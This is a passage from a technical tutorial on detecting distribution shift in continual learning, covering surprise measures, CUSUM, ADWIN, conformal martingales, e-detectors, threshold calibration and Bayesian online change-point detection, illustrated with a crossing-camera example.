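P(change | y) = h P(y; b₀) / [h P(y; b₀) + (1 − h) P(y; b)].

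Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − h) P(y; b) gives

γ = m S_BF / (1 + m S_BF), where m = h / (1 − h).

In the crossing example, let the fresh prior be N(0, 9), which allows for a wide range of new conditions, and let h be 0.01. The fresh prior gives a darkness of 3 a probability density of 0.080, and the confident belief gives it 0.0046. The Bayes factor is about 17.4 and m is 1/99, so the probability of a change is about 0.15. The result depends strongly on how extreme the observation is:

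| Darkness | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise | Bayes factor | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.00002 | 0.32 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2.90 | 0.020 | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 5.38 | 0.044 | 17.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 8.84 | 0.078 | 393 | 80% |

As before, the first two measures here assume a stable world. If the learner also has beliefs about whether a change has happened, observing a darkness of 3 moves its beliefs by about 0.48 nats, eleven times as far as before. So the KL divergence can respond to a shift, as long as the learner considers shifts possible.

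The probability also depends on the hazard rate and the fresh prior, which someone has to choose in advance. With a darkness of 3, a hazard rate of 0.1 would raise the probability to 66%, and a rate of 0.001 would lower it to under 2%. A broader fresh prior of N(0, 100) would halve it to about 8%, because it spreads over a wider range of values and leaves less probability near 3. Wang and colleagues consider the choice of prior difficult and subjective. Choosing one for a neural network is harder still, because a network with random weights poorly describes what a new task will look like.

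### How strongly to adapt

γ also determines how much the learner should change its belief. If no change has happened, it should add the new observation to everything it knew, giving a belief b_keep. If a change has just happened, it should start again from the fresh prior and use only the new observation, giving b_reset. Liakoni and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian inference mixes the two:

b_new = (1 − γ) b_keep + γ b_reset.

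In the example, b_keep is N(0.03, 0.0099) and b_reset is N(2.7, 0.9). With γ = 0.15, the estimated mean moves to 0.43, which is 14% of the way to the new observation. If the learner ruled out a change, the estimate would move only to 0.03, or 1% of the way. If the observed darkness were 0, the learner would hardly adapt. The rule therefore works like a learning rate that rises only when the current belief predicts the observation worse than a fresh start does.

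The exact rule becomes more expensive as the stream grows, because each observation adds another component to the mixture, one for each possible date of the last change. Liakoni and colleagues therefore tested several approximations. The simplest, Variational SMiLe, averages the logarithms of the two beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves, which keeps the result a single normal distribution. If λ is the precision of the old belief (1 divided by its variance) and λ₀ that of the fresh prior, the new precision is

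λ_new = (1 − γ) λ + γ λ₀ + 1.

The precision in the example falls from 100 to 86, so the next observation will have slightly more influence on the estimate of the mean. The estimate itself moves only to 0.035, because averaging logarithms gives more weight to the more confident belief. In practice, users can choose m freely and raise it to speed up forgetting. The only evidence that this approximation stays close to the exact answer comes from simulations, where the three new algorithms estimated parameters better than other approximate methods and about as well as methods that need more computation.

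This model suits a learner that only has to track current conditions. It assumes that the new θ after a change is unrelated to the old one, so b_reset contains no information from before the change. A continual learner that applied the rule directly to its weights would forget what it had learned from daytime data whenever it detected a switch to night. It could still use γ to decide when to save a checkpoint or start a new adapter.

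### Noise and outliers

Some data are permanently unpredictable. If a screen of television static has 10,000 pixels, each equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a Shannon surprise of 6,931 nats. This never falls, because no learner can predict the next frame any better. The static changes the viewer's beliefs about what is on television when it first appears, but further frames soon stop changing them, so Bayesian surprise falls to zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this contrast the "snow-screen paradox". Leaves moving in the wind could have the same effect as static on the crossing software. If the software predicts every pixel of the next image and raises an alarm when Shannon surprise is high, it might keep raising alarms whenever the leaves are moving.

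One remedy is to subtract the surprise of the most probable outcome. On a dartboard where every spot is equally likely, the result is zero for every throw. Bayes factor surprise can also handle static, because a learner that has identified the static predicts it at least as well as a fresh prior does. This works only if the learner's model can represent the noise. Suppose the darkness of the images has a standard deviation of 2, but the program assumes 1. About 5% of ordinary daytime images would then be at least 4 away from the mean, and a learner with the confident belief above would assign each of them at least an 80% probability of being a change.

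Itti and Baldi point out that the measures can also disagree when an observation is very improbable under every hypothesis, because it may not favour any of them. Suppose the crossing program considers only two hypotheses, day and night, and a pigeon sits on the camera. If the image has a probability of one in a million under both, its Shannon surprise is 13.8 nats and its Bayesian surprise is zero. A Bayesian surprise of zero is useful if the pigeon soon flies away, because the learner doesn't need to adapt, but the first image of an electric scooter could give the same two values. Bayesian surprise can't reveal a new class unless one of the learner's hypotheses predicts it better than the others.

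None of the three measures can distinguish a lone outlier from a change when it first appears. Suppose a lorry blocks the light for one image, giving it a darkness of 3, the same as the first image after nightfall. The earlier images are also the same, so any score computed at that moment must be the same in both cases. The model of Liakoni and colleagues has no separate explanation for outliers, so it attributes some of the evidence to a change. If the program also allowed for one-off disturbances, with the same probability of 0.01 and the same range of darkness as a real change, it would give each explanation a probability of 13%. It would need later images to tell them apart, so a detector has to accumulate evidence or keep a belief about the run length.

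### SuRe and the choice of what to remember

Researchers also use surprise to fill a replay buffer, which is a different problem from detecting a change. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, rank the text sequences in each task by

s(z) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}, x),

where x is the input and z_1 to z_T are the tokens of the sequence. They store the highest-ranking sequences. They call this Bayesian surprise, but it is the average Shannon surprise per token. The reasoning is that sequences with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so a small buffer of them may represent the old tasks better than a random sample.

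A T5 model with this buffer reached a final accuracy of 72.1% on the stream of 15 text tasks that Han and colleagues also used. With reservoir sampling, which gives every example in the stream an equal chance of a place in the buffer, it reached 69.1%. Hazard and colleagues then added a second copy of the adapter, whose weights are a running average of the trained adapter's weights. This raised accuracy to 75.1% with the buffer of surprising examples and 72.5% with reservoir sampling.

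However, most of the three-point advantage in the first comparison may come from using the task boundaries. SuRe reserves an equal part of the buffer for each task, whereas reservoir sampling doesn't use the boundaries. In a further test with 500 stored examples, Hazard and colleagues gave random selection the same equal shares and updated the buffer after each task. Random selection scored 72.4%, and selecting by surprise, also with updates after each task, scored 73.1%. With 150 stored examples, random selection was slightly ahead. Two earlier studies they cite found that selecting by surprise performed poorly.

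Ranking examples by surprise also doesn't show whether the data have changed, because some examples are always the most surprising in their task, even without a shift. These may include mislabelled images. InfoRS, an earlier method, addresses this problem by rejecting examples that the updated model still predicts badly. Detecting a shift is harder, because a detector must compare surprise with its normal level and decide when the difference is too large to be due to chance. SuRe doesn't do this and needs to be given the task boundaries. Hazard and colleagues suggest detecting distribution shift as one possible way to remove this requirement.

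### SUNTA and boundaries in video

SUNTA, which Iiyama, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SUNTA*, presented in July 2026, does use surprise to place boundaries. It is a video-prediction model that divides a video into chunks and learns how one chunk leads to the next. Its lower level predicts a hidden state s_t before it sees frame x_t, then revises the prediction once the frame arrives. The surprise is the KL divergence between the two:

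KL( q(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, x_t) ‖ p(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}) ).

A peak in this value marks the start of a new chunk, so the method needs neither class labels nor task labels. It also partly avoids the confident learner's problem, because the belief is about the state of the current frame. The model makes a new prediction of that state for each frame, so the belief does not keep narrowing as data accumulate.

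Iiyama and colleagues tested SUNTA's boundaries on videos of a ball that changes colour when it bounces and of a simulated maze. SUNTA's F1 score, which combines the share of reported boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found, was 0.984 on the ball videos and 0.992 on the maze videos. The next best method, which learns boundaries as part of its model, scored 0.639 and 0.577, and a method that looks for differences between successive internal representations scored 0.467 and 0.174. The researchers also tried a version that started a new chunk every ten frames, a kind of comparison missing for the loss-plateau methods. It predicted distant frames no better than a model without chunks, so the location of the boundaries mattered, at least compared with a fixed ten-frame interval.

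The conditions were much easier than a continual learner's. SUNTA's lower level trained on a fixed dataset for 250,000 steps. Iiyama and colleagues then froze it, because if both levels trained together, the upper level would help the lower one predict the boundaries and the peaks would disappear. A continual learner's loss jump fades for a similar reason. Finding a peak also requires later frames, because the values after it must be lower. The boundaries were recurring events in a simulated world, not lasting changes in the data. Iiyama and colleagues also say that the method could fail where everything is equally unpredictable.

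### Mutual Information Surprise

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed a different meaning for surprise. They argue that a shift in the data need not be surprising if the inputs still reveal as much about the outputs as before. Their measure uses the mutual information I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(y | x) is what remains of it once the input is known. Mutual Information Surprise is the change in the estimated mutual information when m new observations join n old ones:

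MIS = Î_{n+m} − Î_n.

If the true mutual information has not changed, MIS should lie within

log((n + m)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) · log(n + m)/(n + m)

with probability at least 1 − ρ. For 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the margin is ±0.44 nats. A value above the range suggests that the system has found new structure or that noise has fallen. A value below it suggests more noise, a changed process or repetitive data. The test needs at least two new observations, because one alone could be either informative or an error. For a classifier, y is the class label, so the method requires class labels but no task labels.

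In the earlier example, two classes swap sides of the image. Position determines the class just as well after the swap, so the new data have the same mutual information as the old. But the estimate pools both periods, so with 100 old examples and 20 new ones it falls by 0.45 nats, just over the margin. The method can therefore detect this concept shift, although the system has not become surprising by Wang and colleagues' definition.

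Wang and colleagues tested mutual information surprise (MIS) on a simple rule, y = x mod 10. MIS stayed within its expected range when inputs came from a new region that followed the same rule. It fell below the range when random digits replaced the outputs, and rose above it when the new region had outputs that the system had never seen. Shannon and Bayesian surprise fluctuated without a clear pattern. The theorem behind the range assumes far fewer observations than possible outputs. This test started with 100 observations and had only ten possible outputs, so Wang and colleagues had to adjust the range.

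In a second experiment, ten simulated sensors mapped pollution over 450 time steps, with a new source every 50 steps. Wang and colleagues used MIS to adjust how four existing methods chose where to measure and which old data to keep. The average error fell by 24% to 76%.

A competing detector that summed Shannon surprise did much worse. It discarded all earlier data whenever the sum passed 2.3, which happened constantly. This is weak evidence against cumulative tests in general, because the sum did not account for the surprise that ordinary data produce. In the crossing example, the confident learner's Shannon surprise averages 1.42 nats per image when nothing has changed, so such a sum would typically pass 2.3 by the second image.

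## Setting an alarm and limiting false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% is acceptable for a single test, but a monitoring program repeats its test on every batch. At that rate, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms on a stream of 100,000 stable batches. A learner that starts a new adapter after each alarm would end up with about 1,000 adapters for one task.

Making every test stricter limits false alarms but can delay detection. Suppose the program at the crossing measures each image's darkness, and this measurement has variance 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 1 at nightfall. If 100,000 tests equally share a total false alarm probability of 1%, each is allowed a probability of one in ten million, which puts the threshold at 5.2. After nightfall, only about one image in 75,000 is that dark. The average of 50 images would show the change clearly, so an alarm rule should combine evidence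 over many steps.

### Time to false alarm and delay

Two averages describe the performance of an alarm rule. The average time to false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length, is the mean number of steps before the first alarm on a stream whose distribution never changes. The expected delay is the mean number of steps from a change to the alarm that follows.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, because the same threshold applies before and after the change. If the program raises an alarm whenever a single image has a darkness above 2, it takes on average 44 images to raise a false alarm and 6.3 to detect nightfall. With a threshold of 3, those averages rise to 741 and 44.

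The delay can also depend on when the change happens and on the data before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that generally no algorithm is best for every change point, so researchers compare algorithms by their worst-case delay, usually the largest expected delay over all change points and all possible earlier data.

A detector with a long average time to false alarm can still raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raised its first false alarm at step 1 half the time and at step 1,999 otherwise would have an average of 1,000 steps. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any given step. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) also lists a stricter criterion, which limits the probability of any false alarm over the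 entire stream.

### Page's cumulative sum

Page's test adds up likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of an observation x is its probability density after the change, p₁(x), divided by its density before, p₀(x). For the darkness measurements, its logarithm is

log (p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = −(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 0.5.

If the change came at step k, the evidence for it at step t is the sum of x − 0.5 from step k to step t. Earlier observations cancel, because they have the same density whether or not the change happened. Since k is unknown, Page's test uses the k that gives the largest sum. The program doesn't have to try every k. Once a sum falls below zero, starting again at the next step gives a larger one, so a single number is enough:

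S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − 0.5), with S_0 = 0.

The program raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold, here 5. In the following sequence, the mean changes at step 6:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
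| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

The alarm comes at step 13, on the eighth image after the change, although no image has a darkness above 2.1. The step after the sum was last zero gives an estimate of the change point. Here that is step 3, three steps before the actual change. A program that used this estimate to choose a checkpoint would still pick one from before the change.

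Before the change, each image adds −0.5 to the sum on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the change, each image adds 0.5 on average, so the sum reaches 5 after about 10 images.

The average time to false alarm is at least e⁵, or about 148 steps. To show this, let R_t be the sum, over every possible change point k, of the product of the likelihood ratios from step k to step t. When nothing has changed, a likelihood ratio has a mean of 1, because ∫ p₀ (p₁/p₀) = ∫ p₁ = 1. Each product therefore has a mean of 1, and R_t has a mean of t. This equality also holds at the time of the first alarm, T, so the mean of R_T equals the mean of T. At an alarm, the largest product is at least e⁵, and R_T is at least as large as that product, so the mean of T is at least e⁵.

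Exact calculations give a much longer time. SAS, a statistical software company, tabulates both averages for this rule:

| Threshold | Lower bound on time to false alarm | Tabulated time to false alarm | Delay, shift of 0.5 | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 55 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 148 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
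| 6 | 403 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising the threshold by 1 adds only two steps to the delay in detecting a shift of 1, but it nearly triples the average time to a false alarm. For a 1% chance of a false alarm in 100,000 steps, that average must be about 10 million steps. Under a standard approximation, this requires a threshold of about 14.3 and gives a delay of about 29 steps, compared with 75,000 for the test on single images.

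These figures are for a rule that detects only increases. Running a second sum for decreases halves the time to false alarm, to 465 steps at a threshold of 5.

The amount subtracted at each step should be half the smallest shift worth detecting. If that amount is 0.5, a shift of 0.5 doesn't make the cumulative sum rise on average, so it takes 38 steps to detect. LargeMonitor's cumulative sum also subtracts an allowance.

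A limit on single observations can detect large shifts faster than a cumulative sum. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a limit of three standard deviations detects a shift of 3 in 2.0 steps, compared with 2.6 for the two-sided sum, but takes 43.9 steps to detect a shift of 1. Inspectors often use both. They can also restart the sum at half its threshold after an alarm, in case their correction did not work. This cuts the sum's delay for a shift of 1 from 10.4 to 6.4 steps and reduces the time to a false alarm only from 465 to 430.

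Page's test needs no task labels, and it needs class labels only if the signal it monitors is computed from them, as a classifier's loss is. The likelihood ratio it uses is harder to obtain for images than for a single measurement. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* describes an alternative called an online kernel cumulative sum, which compares recent windows of data with a stored reference sample.

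### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed how the best possible delay grows as false alarms become rarer. If the average time to false alarm must be at least γ, the worst-case delay of any rule is at least approximately

log γ / D,

where D is the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one, or the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change. Page's test reaches this limit as γ grows. Later work proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when both distributions are known and the observations are independent.

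For a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean moves by d, D is d²/2. With d = 1 and γ = 931, the formula gives 13.7 steps, but the tabulated delay is 10.4. The formula describes how fast the delay grows with γ and leaves out a constant. Each tenfold increase in γ adds about 4.6 steps when d is 1, but about 460 when d is 0.1.

Improving the signal can therefore shorten the delay much more than refining the alarm rule. For example, if nightfall shifts a pretrained encoder's feature by one standard deviation but average brightness by only half a standard deviation, detecting the shift with the feature takes about a quarter as many images.

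### ADWIN

Page's test needs the average before the change and a guess at the size of the change. ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. At every step, it tries different ways to divide the window into n₀ older values and n₁ newer ones. It detects a change if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

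√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

ADWIN then drops the older values. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so the user doesn't have to choose its length. To save memory, ADWIN stores summaries of blocks of values and checks for a change only at the boundaries between blocks.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 predictions and then 30%. With δ = 1%, ADWIN needs about 195 predictions after the change to detect it. But δ limits the false-alarm probability at each step, so the guarantee allows 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 steps. The actual number is usually lower because the threshold is conservative. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) nevertheless find that existing detectors based on a learner's errors miss few changes but tend to raise many false alarms.

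*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that early detectors of this kind, including ADWIN, relied on class labels, which are usually missing after deployment. ADWIN can monitor any bounded signal, such as the classifier's confidence, but it then detects changes in confidence rather than accuracy.

### Betting that the data have changed

A test martingale can limit the probability of a false alarm over an entire stream, however long. It tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. The program raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100.

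Suppose the gambler stops at that point. If the probability of ever reaching 100 were above 1%, expected wealth would be above 1, which fair bets make impossible. This is Ville's inequality, which in general is

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A simple bet uses u, the share of scores from stable data that fall below the new score. Without a change, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler's wealth is multiplied by

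1 + ε (u − 0.5),

where ε, between −2 and 2, may depend only on earlier data. With ε = 1, a score of u = 0.9 multiplies wealth by 1.4, and 14 such scores in a row raise it from 1 to 111.

Calculating u normally requires knowing the distribution of stable scores. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) notes that detectors based on an assumed distribution become less reliable when the assumption is wrong, and that detectors designed for changes in the mean give no guarantee for changes that leave the mean the same. Conformal martingales avoid both problems by ranking each new score among the scores seen so far. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally likely, then each new score is equally likely to take any rank, regardless of earlier ranks.

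A drawback of this ranking is that scores from after a change gradually join the comparison group. Suppose the program has scores for 100 daytime images, and every night image is darker than all of them. The first night image ranks in the darkest 1%. After 100 night images, on average 25% of the earlier images are darker than a new one, and after 900, 45% are. Night images therefore come to look ordinary.

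### E-detectors and late changes

A gambler can lose heavily before a late change. Betting with ε = 1 through 1,000 stable steps typically divides the gambler's wealth by about e⁴⁵. Recovering this loss would take about 134 steps, even if every later score had u = 0.9.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, address this by adding a new gambler with one unit of money at every step. Total wealth is

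R_t = L_t (R_{t−1} + 1),

where L_t is the factor by which the bet multiplies wealth. L_t can be a likelihood ratio or any other factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1 when nothing has changed. An alarm at R_t ≥ 1/α has an average time to false alarm of at least 1/α, by the argument that gave e⁵ for Page's test.

The data before the change need not have a fixed distribution. Shin and colleagues applied their test to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. The test assumed only that the average margin was at most −1 before the improvement and that no margin exceeded 80 points. Set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, it detected the improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

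*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, for a detector of this type with threshold A, the probability of a false alarm in the first m steps is at most m/A. A threshold of 10 million therefore limits the probability to 1% over 100,000 steps. To limit it over an endless stream, the program can start each new gambler with less than the last and keep the total of these starting amounts to at most one unit. The smaller starting amounts make the detection delay grow with the logarithm of the time before the change.

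*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) proves that this logarithmic growth is unavoidable for any method that limits false alarms over an entire stream. The paper's detector divides its initial money among all possible starting times, so the share that enters just after a change has lost nothing on earlier samples. On artificial data and corrupted photographs, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods when 4,000 to 8,000 stable samples preceded the change. Its only settings are the permitted error probabilities.

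The detector compares scores with a fixed reference set that new data can't enter. However, ranks from a finite reference set are slightly wrong, and a gambler could profit from the error even if the distribution hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues therefore apply a penalty to each bet, following earlier work by Shaer and colleagues. In the simplest version, with 1,000 reference scores and 99% confidence, a bet on a change is profitable only if the change moves the average of u by more than about 0.05. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in darkness moves it by only 0.03, so it would probably go undetected. A reference set of 10,000 would reduce the penalty to about 0.016. The detector also needs a lot of computation, and the total grows slightly faster than the square of the stream's length.

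### Monitoring confidence and error

These guarantees apply to whichever score the program monitors. POEM, the method introduced in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024), monitors the entropy of a classifier's predictions, which is low when the classifier is confident. It records the entropies for held-out images from the original distribution, then bets on whether new entropies tend to be higher or lower, adjusting ε based on past results. It also trains the network's normalisation layers to bring the entropies back to their original distribution. Neither the monitoring nor the adaptation needs class labels.

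Bar and colleagues tested POEM on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of corruption. On one corruption at a time, at the highest severity, POEM raised a Vision Transformer's average accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, while EATA, the best competing method, reached 64.14%. With a ResNet-50, POEM reached 38.90% and EATA 38.63%. POEM was also the most accurate on streams that changed corruption every 1,000 images. On uncorrupted images, ε stayed near zero and the network barely changed.

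These accuracies measure adaptation, so they are only indirect evidence about detection. Wealth did grow even after the mildest change in brightness. But POEM bets only on the average of u, so a change that made some images easier and others harder could leave that average the same. Bar and colleagues also warn that a change in class proportions could trigger unnecessary adaptation.

A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to its errors, so Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, trained a second model to predict the first model's errors from its inputs. Training and calibration require class labels, but monitoring does not. The predictions explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error in the main experiment, so the researchers used them just to flag inputs likely to have large errors. Their method raises an alarm when a confidence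 bound, valid at every step, shows that the share of flagged inputs has risen.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of inputs flagged by mistake does not rise after deployment, which nobody can check without labels. The guarantee also does not cover missed changes, and if the correct answers change but the inputs do not, the flags cannot reveal it. The test also reacts slowly after a long stable period because it averages over the whole stream. If the share of flagged inputs jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 stable steps, the overall average takes about 530 steps to reach 11%. After 100,000 stable steps, it takes about 5,300.

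Across artificial shifts in four datasets, the flagging method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were for harmless ones. A version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were for harmless shifts. The comparison is uneven because the two methods were scored against different sets of harmful shifts. A shift counted as harmful if the same type of detector raised an alarm when given the true errors, which made 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts harmful for the flagging method and 1,218 for the other.

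Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on US census data from individual states in 2014, applied them to other states and years, and judged two detection methods by the classifiers' actual error. The flagging method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were for harmless ones. Its alarms came about 430 steps after the shift on average. Tracking the average predicted error detected 1% of harmful shifts, and 19% of its alarms were for harmless ones.

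*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors the true error, so it needs labels. It ranks each error among earlier ones and uses a martingale to bet on the ranks. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the system trains a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones and uses it to reweight the old errors. If the reweighted errors explain the new ones, the main alarm does not sound. If it does sound, this suggests an extreme covariate shift when the input monitor has also detected a change, and a concept shift otherwise.

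For concept shifts in three datasets, Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with a method that tracks how often correct answers fall outside the model's predicted range. The table gives average delays in steps:

| Dataset | 1% false-alarm limit over the whole stream: WATCH | Tracking errors | Average time to false alarm of 20,000: WATCH | Tracking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
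| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected shifts at least three times faster under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker one, its advantage was smaller, and it had none on the bicycle data, although Prinster and colleagues describe it as significantly faster overall. Reweighting avoided alarms about harmless covariate shifts but did not speed up detection, since ordinary conformal martingales had almost the same delays.

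WATCH monitors a model that is not training. A continual learner could still benefit from an alarm about a shift that leaves its errors low, because training on the new inputs may cause forgetting.

### Why the guarantees fail in continual learning

Batches from a real stream are often correlated. Suppose every car at the crossing stays for ten images, all equally dark. A car with a darkness of 1 adds 0.5 to Page's sum ten times, enough to raise it from 0 to 5. About 16% of cars are at least that dark, so the average time to false alarm is at most 63 images, not 931.

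Martingales have the same weakness. A gambler who sees one dark image of a waiting car can predict the next, so a bet that would be fair for independent images becomes profitable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), a paper on software for these tests, notes that Ville's inequality applies only if the betting factors remain valid given the past. Using one image per car would restore most of the independence but slow detection.

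The signal can also move because the model is training. If the program recorded the average loss early on, a later shift may only raise the improved learner's loss back to that average, so Page's sum stays near zero. ADWIN can raise false alarms because it treats the improvement as a change. With POEM, adaptation brings the entropies back towards normal and limits the growth of wealth, which hides a change that is still present.

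Liu and colleagues require the score to come from a fixed function, such as a frozen encoder. The checkpoint test, with its shrinking error allowance, keeps each scoring model fixed only long enough to test one window. Even with a fixed scorer, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm only until the first alarm. If the program restarts the test after every alarm with a 1% limit, the total probability of a false alarm grows with each restart.

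A third problem arises when researchers tune a threshold on a benchmark with known task boundaries. This uses task labels, even if the learner never receives them, and can hide a high false-alarm rate. A detector with an average time to false alarm of 5,000 steps would raise about one false alarm on a benchmark of ten 500-step tasks, but about 20 during a stable stretch of 100,000 steps in a deployed system.

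### Setting a threshold from a stable stretch

A user can set a threshold without known boundaries by using a stretch of data that is probably stable. For Page's sum, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the scores of a frozen model over the stretch, and compare the first half with the second. A trend suggests that the data were not stable.
2. Estimate the average and standard deviation from many scores. With 16 independent scores, the estimated average is typically wrong by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An error of that size in the wrong direction cuts the time to false alarm at a threshold of 5 from 931 steps to 142.
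3. Choose the smallest shift worth detecting and subtract half of it at each step.
4. Choose an acceptable average time to false alarm, based on the cost of responding to one.
5. Join random blocks of consecutive scores into long artificial streams. The blocks should be longer than the time over which scores stay correlated, or the streams will look more independent than the real data.
6. Run the detector on these streams and raise the threshold until the average time to false alarm reaches the target. Check how many alarms come early as well.
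7. Add the chosen shift to the scores partway through each stream and measure the delay. If it is too long, look for a better signal or accept more false alarms.
8. Test the threshold on a separate stable stretch. Roughly 30,000 steps without an alarm are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 steps.

An unnoticed change in the original stretch would increase the estimated standard deviation and probably make the threshold too high. The stretch should include ordinary variation, such as busy and quiet hours at the crossing, or the detector will treat that variation as a change.

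If there is too little stable history to calibrate a threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend setting it to 1/α. For an average time to false alarm of 10,000 steps, the threshold for Page's sum is then log 10,000, or about 9.2. With independent normal scores, a calibrated threshold would be about 7.4, so the safer threshold detects a shift of one standard deviation about four steps later. Using 1/α still requires betting factors with a mean of at most 1 given the past, so it does not solve the problem of the waiting car.

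## Estimating the time since the last change

Page's test gives an alarm and a single estimate of the change point, and its user has to guess the size of the shift in advance. Bayesian online change-point detection instead keeps a probability for every possible time of the last change and updates these probabilities with each observation. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presented the best-known version. Like Page's test, it needs no task labels, and it needs class labels only if the monitored signal depends on them.

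### Segments and hazards

The method divides the stream into segments at the change points. Within a segment, observations are independent draws from one distribution with parameters θ. At each change point, θ takes a new value drawn from the prior, as in the model of Liakoni and colleagues. Anyone who knew when the last change happened could therefore ignore all earlier data.

The run length, the number of steps since the last change point, can only grow by one or drop to zero. The hazard function H(τ) is the probability that a segment ends at its τ-th step, given that it has lasted that long:

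H(τ) = P(length = τ) / P(length ≥ τ).

If a segment were equally likely to last one, two, three or four steps, the hazard H would be 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 at those steps. Most users choose a constant hazard h, which makes a change equally likely at every step and gives segments an average length of 1/h. At the crossing, a hazard that was low after dawn and rose towards dusk would be more realistic.

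### The recursion

For each possible run length r, the program stores a weight w_r, which is the probability of that run length given the data so far, and a belief about θ based only on the last r observations. When a new observation x arrives, it does the following:

1. Prediction: it calculates π_r, the probability density that each belief gives to x.
2. Growth: run length r becomes r + 1, with weight w_r π_r (1 − h).
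3. Change point: run length 0 receives a contribution from every old run length, Σ_r w_r π_r h.
4. Normalisation: it divides the new weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. Statistics: it updates each belief with x and gives run length 0 the fresh prior.

The last step is quick if a few running totals, called sufficient statistics, contain everything the data reveal about θ. For a normal distribution with known variance, the number of observations and their sum are enough. In pseudocode, with a variance of 1 and a fresh prior with mean m0 and precision p0 (1 divided by its variance), the method is:

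```
w = [1];  mean = [m0];  prec = [p0]

for each observation x:
    for each run length r:
        pi[r] = normal density of x, with mean mean[r]
                and variance 1 + 1/prec[r]
        new_w[r+1]    = w[r] * pi[r] * (1 - h)
        new_prec[r+1] = prec[r] + 1
        new_mean[r+1] = (prec[r] * mean[r] + x) / (prec[r] + 1)

    new_w[0]    = h * sum over r of (w[r] * pi[r])
    new_prec[0] = p0
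    new_mean[0] = m0

    w    = new_w / sum(new_w)
    mean = new_mean;  prec = new_prec
```

Adams and MacKay's equation uses H(r + 1) where their printed algorithm uses H(r). The two agree only when the hazard is constant.

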